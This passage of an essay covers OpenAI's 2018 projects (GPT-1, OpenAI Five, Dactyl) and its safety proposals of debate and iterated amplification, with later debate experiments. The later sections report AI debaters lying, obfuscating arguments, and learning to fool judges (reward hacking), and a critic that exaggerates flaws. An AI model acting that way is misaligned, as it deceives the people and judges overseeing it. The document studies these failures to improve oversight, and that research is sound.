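OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-1 built on earlier work. In 2015, Google researchers had pretrained an LSTM and fine-tuned it to classify documents. ULMFiT, published a few months before GPT-1, had shown that a single pretrained LSTM could set records on many classification datasets. ELMo had applied pretraining to a broad range of tasks, but with a custom network for each. GPT-1 used ULMFiT's method with a transformer and, like ELMo, applied it to a broad range of tasks.

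GPT-1 held its lead for four months. In October 2018 Google published BERT, a transformer that learned by predicting hidden words in a text from the context on both sides. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a suite of language tasks, compared with GPT-1's 72.8. That version of BERT was about three times GPT-1's size and was also trained on Wikipedia, so the two-sided context doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI kept training its models to predict text from left to right. Seeing both sides helps a model classify a sentence but is little use for writing one, because the words to the right don't exist yet.

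### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a much larger project, and it directly tested self-play, which Brockman had called a credible path to AGI. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five players, each controlling a "hero", try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI (2018) had its system act on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 moves per game, whereas a chess game usually ends within 40 moves and a game of Go within 150. A hero has about 1,000 valid actions at each move, compared with 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Most of the map is hidden, so players must guess what the enemy is doing.

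The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI had published the year before. The network assigns a probability to every action, and an action is sampled from those probabilities. After a batch of play, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted. It makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and actions that did worse less likely. PPO limits how far the probabilities can move in one update, so a few lucky results can't undo earlier training.

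The reward for an action may come only minutes later, so the weight given to distant rewards matters a great deal. A reward t moves away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. At 7.5 moves a second, γ = 0.998 halves the weight every 46 seconds. OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997 during training, which lengthened this half-life to about five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second. The existing algorithm was enough when OpenAI ran it on a very large scale, although many researchers, including OpenAI's, had believed that planning so far ahead would need new kinds of algorithm, such as ones that divide a long task into subgoals.

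Each hero had its own LSTM, and the five networks had no channel for talking to one another. OpenAI got them to cooperate through the reward. A hero earned points for the things human players keep track of, such as kills, deaths and wealth, minus the other team's average. Its reward was then

(1 − τ) × its own points + τ × the team's average

OpenAI called τ "team spirit" and raised it from 0 to 1 during training. The heroes therefore started out optimizing their own individual rewards, which makes it easiest to tell whose action earned what, and ended up optimizing only the team's reward.

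OpenAI Five ran on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores and played 180 years of Dota every day, 80% of it against its current self and 20% against past versions. It did not learn from human games. At first its heroes wandered aimlessly. After several days they were following basic human strategies, and by early June the system was beating amateur teams.

On 5 August OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against strong players, most of whom had played professionally. It won the first two games and lost the third, in which the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Later that month it lost both games it played at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, one to the Brazilian professional team paiN Gaming and one to a team of Chinese veterans.

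OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2. In June, OpenAI fixed the choice of heroes and left out wards, which reveal parts of the map, and the monster Roshan, though it called both central to professional play. By August it had added both and allowed a pool of 18 heroes out of more than 100, but hand-written scripts still decided which items to buy. *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot*, a LessWrong post on the June announcement, objects that such restrictions remove much of the game's long-term planning, a large part of which is choosing heroes and items to suit the opponent. The post still calls the result more surprising than a computer beating people at Go.

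OpenAI kept training the same system, which beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. It was the first time an AI system had defeated the world champions of an esport. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the total training compute at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. By OpenAI's count, the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota, up from 10,000 at The International, and won 99.9% of games against the version that lost there. It could still play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

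OpenAI then let the public play the system for four days to see whether people could find a trick that beats it every time, which one match can't show. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99% excluding the 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

Critics also asked whether the contest was fair. OpenAI Five received positions, health and inventories as numbers all at once from the game, while a person has to look at the screen and click around for some of them. Its average reaction time was 80 milliseconds, faster than any person's. OpenAI answered that these advantages matter most in one-on-one play and that people had learned to adapt to its earlier one-on-one bot. It also slowed the reaction time to 200 milliseconds before the August match and reported no change in how the system played. Berner and colleagues wrote that they used the game's data because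 they were studying strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have taken many times the computing power.

The answer on reaction time is reasonably good, but the answer on data is weaker. The cost explains why OpenAI gave the system direct access to the data, but not how much this helped. Berner and colleagues did not believe that it biased the comparison much, but they offered no experiment to support that. Still, the defeats at The International show that perfect information about the visible map was not enough to beat professionals.

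### Dactyl

Dactyl was OpenAI's attempt to apply the same method outside games. A five-fingered robot hand held a block on its palm and had to turn it to a given orientation, then to another, until it dropped the block. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom, compared with seven for a typical robot arm. Learning the task by trial and error on a real hand would have taken years, and nobody could simulate the hand accurately. According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), the simulator could not reproduce the soft rubber of the fingertips or the stretching of the tendons, and contact between two objects is hard to model even in principle.

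OpenAI's solution was to train on many inaccurate simulations rather than a single careful one. At the start of each attempt, the computer chose new physical properties at random. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that friction varied by up to 30% either way and the weights of the block and the hand by up to 50%. Gravity also changed a little, and the simulator added delays, noise and small random shoves. A network that can handle all these variations has a good chance of handling the real world, because the real world is effectively another variation.

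Dactyl's controller was an LSTM, a network with memory, so it could adapt to the variation it was in, for example by inferring the block's weight in the first few moments. In simulation it managed about twice as many rotations as a controller without memory. The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block's orientation and the target, plus 5 points for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. OpenAI trained a separate network to find the block in images from three cameras, randomising the lighting, colours, textures and camera positions during training.

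Dactyl used OpenAI Five's training code unchanged. It gathered about 100 years of experience in 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs. OpenAI then ran the controller on the real hand, with no further training, and counted rotations until the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50.

On the real hand, the median was 13 rotations with tracking markers on the block, and the best run reached the limit of 50. With cameras, the median was 11.5 and the best run 46. A controller trained without randomisation had a median of 0 and a best run of 6. In simulation, the randomised controller had a median of 50 with exact positions and 33 with cameras. Randomisation therefore made the controller work on the real hand, but its medians there were still well under half of those in simulation. Learning the task in a single fixed simulation takes about 3 years of experience, and nearly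 all the rest of the hundred years went into learning to handle the randomised conditions.

How widely the method worked depended on what the engineers had varied. OpenAI trained a new controller for an eight-sided prism with the same settings it had used for the block, and this worked, but the hand failed with a sphere after a few turns, perhaps because nobody had randomised how things roll. Although Dactyl could see the block with ordinary cameras, it needed a cage of 16 tracking cameras to locate its own fingertips. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate* (2018) called the hand far too clumsy for a factory or a warehouse.

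In October 2019 Dactyl solved a Rubik's cube with one hand. A roboticist quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* considered this much harder than turning a block. An ordinary program worked out the moves and the hand carried them out, succeeding on about one in five of the hardest scrambles. Sutskever had promised Musk in June 2017, according to emails OpenAI later released, that the hand would master this or one of two similar tricks within six months. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021.

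### Self-play and prediction

OpenAI ended its announcement of Dactyl by describing a cycle of developing a learning algorithm, scaling it up on hard simulated tasks, and applying the result to the real world. It wrote that repeating this cycle at increasing scale was "the primary route we are pursuing" towards safe AGI. This strategy matched the private emails of 2017 and early 2018. OpenAI's proposal for training AI by debate also relied on self-play.

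OpenAI Five used about 800 times as much compute as GPT-1, though some of that compute was used in 2019. Dactyl used about 17 GPU-days, compared with about 240 for GPT-1, but it also needed thousands of CPU cores to run its simulations.

OpenAI's preference was reasonable given the evidence that summer. GPT-1 had improved on specialised systems by a few points and soon lost its records to Google, while OpenAI Five was doing something its makers had thought impossible with existing methods. Self-play also has the advantage that the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, so useful practice never runs out.

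Self-play rewards only what wins the game. After 45,000 years of it, OpenAI Five could play Dota with 17 heroes and do nothing else, and Dactyl reused its training code but none of its skill. By contrast, a single month of pretraining improved GPT-1's results on every task in the ablation tests. Books contain traces of an enormous number of tasks, whereas programmers have to build everything in a simulator themselves. This difference in how much learning carried over to other tasks was visible in June 2018, and I think it was better evidence about routes to general ability than the strength of either system.

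OpenAI acted on it within a year. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, plotted results on reading comprehension, translation, summarising and question answering against model size, all without fine-tuning. GPT-3 followed in 2020. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, argued then that weak learning from raw data had long held back reinforcement learning and robotics, and that large pretrained models could supply the missing understanding of the world.

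OpenAI later returned to reinforcement learning, this time applying it to pretrained models. In 2022 it used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five and Dactyl, to train GPT-3 to give answers that people preferred, and this work led to ChatGPT. From late 2024, starting with o1, it used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, largely on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the answer. This works largely because the models are already pretrained. OpenAI Five started with random parameters and had to find every useful action by chance, whereas a pretrained language model's first attempt at a problem is often nearly right, so there is something worth rewarding from the start.

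Pretraining is still improving. Jakub Pachocki, who worked on both OpenAI Five and Dactyl and is now OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He measures pretraining progress by log-perplexity, which is GPT-1's L₁ averaged over the tokens with the sign reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from his figures that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

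The same figures suggest that reinforcement learning accounted for much of the progress in between. GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and a change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison, so the apparent lack of progress in text prediction could be partly an artefact. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and the later stages let the model use it, which fits both accounts.

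## Debate, iterated amplification and Spinning Up: the safety work

OpenAI Five could learn by self-play because a program can determine who won a game of Dota, but no program can score an economic policy that way. For tasks like that, researchers ask people to demonstrate good behaviour or to judge it. This stops working once people can no longer tell good behaviour from bad, because training then rewards whatever looks good. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) warned that a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

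OpenAI promised safety research in its Charter, and in 2018 it published two proposals for this problem, debate in May and iterated amplification in October. Both use AI systems to help people supervise AI systems, an approach researchers now call scalable oversight.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so a single model can learn it by self-play. After training, users need only the opening answer, because an agent that has learned to expect a strong opponent should open with an answer it can defend.

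The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and a model trained to win will become honest. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as a hypothesis to test with real judges and real questions.

The post announcing the work, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. Comparing every destination on every point would produce a tree of arguments far too large to read, but the debate follows only one branch. If Alice had a better reply, she would have used it, so the branch that two strong players choose is evidence about all the other branches. Similarly, a novice at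 Go can't judge a professional's move but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out.

Irving and colleagues made this more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require. They replaced the human judge with a fast program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and gave the agents unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can then answer the questions in the class P, those that a fast program can solve. If one agent proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, they can reach NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a filled-in sudoku. An opponent adds another level, because Alice now needs a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. With more rounds, Alice wins if

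∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The first debater can win on question q if she has an opening statement x₀ such that for every reply x₁ she has a further statement x₂, and so on, after which the judge H decides for her. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Experts believe this class is much larger than NP.

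Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is false, and Bob picks that half. Say she gives the correct four for 0–7 and a false three for 8–15. Bob picks 8–15, she splits it again, and the lie has to go somewhere each time:

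| Range Bob picks | Alice's claim | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge has only done addition so far, and now checks a single number. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to pick. Each round halves the range, so about 40 rounds would settle the count up to a trillion. But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and this requirement later caused serious problems.

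### Six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few non-black pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The winner was the player whose digit the judge then rated more likely. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was fairly hard for the honest player, because the liar could try all nine false digits for each image and needed only one to succeed. But the liar had to name the digit before play began. When it could change its claim during the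 game, the honest player won on only 74.4% of images with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

This supports the idea that an image contains better evidence for the truth than for a lie, but we can learn little about people from it. The judge had no prior opinions and no arguments to follow, and the players could not lie about a pixel, whereas an agent debating in words can lie about almost anything. The players also chose their moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations, with free access to the judge, rather than by learning to debate. OpenAI also built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, saying anything they liked but revealing only one true pixel each. In informal games among staff, the honest player tended to win there too.

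### Reasons to worry

Irving and colleagues listed many ways debate might fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a judge might side with a falsehood whatever the opposing agent says. The dispute might depend on concepts unfamiliar to the judge. Training could also go in circles. Once both agents became honest, they might forget how to expose lies because they no longer encountered any, and whichever agent started lying again would then win. Debate takes more computation than training a model to answer directly, so a careless competitor might skip it. OpenAI also noted that debate doesn't address models that behave differently in situations unlike their training.

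They also admitted that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They had looked for a safer alternative, such as rewarding both agents for honesty, but the agents could then agree on a consistent lie and both be rewarded.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, liked the paper but questioned several of these points. He argued that short debates would favour answers with short justifications. An agent asked to write software might neglect good design, which takes a long time to defend, and concentrate on speed, which is easy to demonstrate. Dai also saw a problem with conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, because even a well-calibrated Alice will be overconfident about some of them, and Bob can put all his effort into finding the worst one. Irving replied that a preference for short arguments might also be a preference for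 answers we can be confident in, and that what matters is whether debate then gives a vague answer or a misleading one.

Dai also objected to the suggestion that Bob could protect the judge from manipulation by pointing it out. Bob would have to recognise the trick and explain it before it worked, and nobody knows whether all human weaknesses can be countered this way. Christiano replied that he was not convinced debate would defend against manipulation either.

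### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, a person teaches a model by working with copies of it. Given a hard question, the person asks the copies a series of easier ones and combines their answers into an answer to the original. The model then learns to predict that combined answer directly. The improved model gives the person better help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

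At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can do alone. In one test task, 64 items are linked by arrows in a random but fixed pattern, each item pointing to one other, and the task is to find where you end up after following 13 arrows from a given item. H can look up single arrows, which is enough for questions about two or three steps. Once X has learned to answer those, H can go six steps by asking X for three steps and then three more from there. To go 13, H asks for six steps, then six more, and looks up the last arrow. The number of steps X can handle roughly doubles each time, and X eventually answers directly, without the subquestions.

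The other four tasks were finding the shortest path through a network, finding the root of a tree, evaluating a chain of formulas, and summing a function over many inputs. X learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though X used about twice as much computation per question. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question.

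No person took part in these experiments, though. H was a short program that already contained a correct way of splitting each problem. Christiano and colleagues said their results gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks, which the whole method assumes. Their example of such a task was choosing between two designs for a city's transport system. A person could ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each, then split usefulness into routes, capacity and reliability. The split does not have to be efficient, because X can learn as long as a person working with ten copies of X does even slightly better than one copy alone.

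Organisations can do things that no member could do alone, which is decent evidence for the assumption. But much expertise consists of judgement that experts can't break into steps, and errors accumulate. Even in the toy tasks, the combined answers were slightly less accurate than the simpler answers they were built from.

Irving and colleagues wrote that they came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. The two methods correspond to two equivalent definitions of PSPACE, one based on games and the other on repeatedly breaking problems into smaller ones. In amplification a person chooses the subquestions and could easily miss the one that matters, whereas in debate an opponent is rewarded for finding it. Amplification avoids training anything to win arguments, but Irving said at the time that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on that advantage.

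Amplification became a common starting point for later proposals, several of which appear in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In 2021 OpenAI applied a similar idea to real text, training GPT-3 to summarise whole books by summarising passages and then summarising those summaries. Researchers have since tested debate more than amplification.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

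In the second half of 2019, OpenAI tried debate with people in every role. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates over tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. Free-form debate fell short even when clever judges spent about an hour. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the conversation away from weak points.

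The team responded by requiring debaters to break their arguments into explicit claims and then argue about just one of them. When dishonest debaters exploited vague wording, the team let opponents question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy did not know how the argument had developed since then, so it could not adjust its answers to fit.

These rules helped, but the team then met a problem it could not fix. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called it the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published the factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X either. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano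 thought a judge could see through this example, but they could build arguments of the same type for every physics question they were studying, and those were hard to tell from honest ones.

A debater can support a false answer with a claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, then support that claim in the same way, and so on. In a version using formal logic, two rounds produce four claims, exactly one of them false, and ten rounds would produce 1,024. A judge who checks a few of the 1,024 will almost certainly find nothing wrong, just as in an honest argument.

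The prime-counting game avoids this only because Bob has unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, we can trust only arguments small enough for the debaters to check in full. In the complexity analogy, debate then falls from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also use random numbers. It loses almost all of its theoretical advantage over a single agent. Amplification has the same weakness, since a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and nobody can detect this without working through the whole tree of sub-questions.

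*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer by changing the second debater's task. Alice still breaks her argument into claims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA-2048 case, Bob could give each claim a 50% chance. Alice can't factor the number either, so she couldn't show which estimate was wrong, and Bob wins if neither debater can find the flaw.

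The drawback is that Alice sometimes loses when she is right, because her argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts must not overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable, since human judgements are imprecise anyway. Rejecting a good argument is also safer than accepting a bad one. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of their main theorem. The protocol may work less well in practice than in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of it with language models and reinforcement learning, and they report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

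Irving did this work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has made debate part of its alignment programme. In 2025, researchers there also sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) in which debate training makes the system honest. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this safety case depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward and on other assumptions, including one about obfuscated arguments. Theorists are still improving the rules of debate, most recently in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that this literature has mostly addressed whether a judge can check an answer, and has neglected whether a model trained through debate would learn to give the right one.

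### Debate between language models

Once language models could argue in words, researchers tested debate by hiding information from the judge, typically a long story that only the debaters could read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results. Short debates did not help human judges in 2022. In 2023 researchers hired half of New York University's debate team, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. Two studies in 2024 used language models as debaters. One found that debate helped weaker judges when the story was hidden, and the other found that when nothing was hidden, debate gave no consistent gain over letting the judge answer directly. Some of the benefit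 therefore probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't see, which is useful but does not show that a judge can supervise a better thinker.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further by training the debaters. But the researchers assigned each side its answer, so they could not test whether a model that chose its own answer would become more honest.

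The closest test so far of the 2018 proposal is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model wrote a solution as Alice and argued as Bob that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

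When Alice trained without an opponent, her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell because she was learning to fool the judge. With Bob as her opponent, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed up. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and Alice's peak alone. The stability matters more than the gain of two percentage points, because on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

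Bob, however, was not an honest critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's own commentary, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that he wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early runs he won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right, and her accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit his critiques to 150 words. Until they did, refuting the truth was easier than defending it, which counts against the central claim of 2018. Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that only Alice's first answer goes to users, so Bob may lie as long as he makes her more accurate. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the word limit also prevents Bob from explaining subtle mistakes, which are the main reason to want a critic.

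Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge, using programming and logic problems without any training. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

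Carro and colleagues used human judges to test the first worry on the 2018 list, that people believe what they want to hear. They chose unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a pair of statements, one true and one false. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not rise after consultancy. When groups of judges voted, with more confident judges' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Irving and colleagues had suggested such panels in 2018.

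These are real improvements, but random guessing would be right half the time, and the OpenAI team had wanted 90%. AI judges did no better overall. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The results for AI judges matter because Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI to do nearly all the judging, with people writing the rules and auditing the results.

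No leading laboratory appears to have said that it trains its released models by debate. OpenAI has pursued half of the idea by training models to write critiques. These critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although they sometimes described problems that did not exist.

### Spinning Up

On 8 November 2018 OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free online course in reinforcement learning with neural networks, written mainly by Joshua Achiam. It contained an introduction to the theory, an essay on how to become a researcher, a reading list of key papers, exercises, and short, readable programs for six standard algorithms, including PPO, which had trained OpenAI Five and Dactyl. OpenAI meant the course for people with little experience of machine learning. It had found through its own training programmes that such people could become competent quickly with good guidance,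 and existing code was often too complicated to learn from.

OpenAI saw the course as relevant to safety because it expected deep learning, and reinforcement learning in particular, to be central to powerful AI. Safety methods would have to work with these techniques, so in its view people who asked how they could contribute to AI safety should learn how such systems work. The reading list had a short section on safety, with papers on learning from human preferences and on exploring without causing damage. Most of the course, though, taught skills equally useful for making AI more capable.
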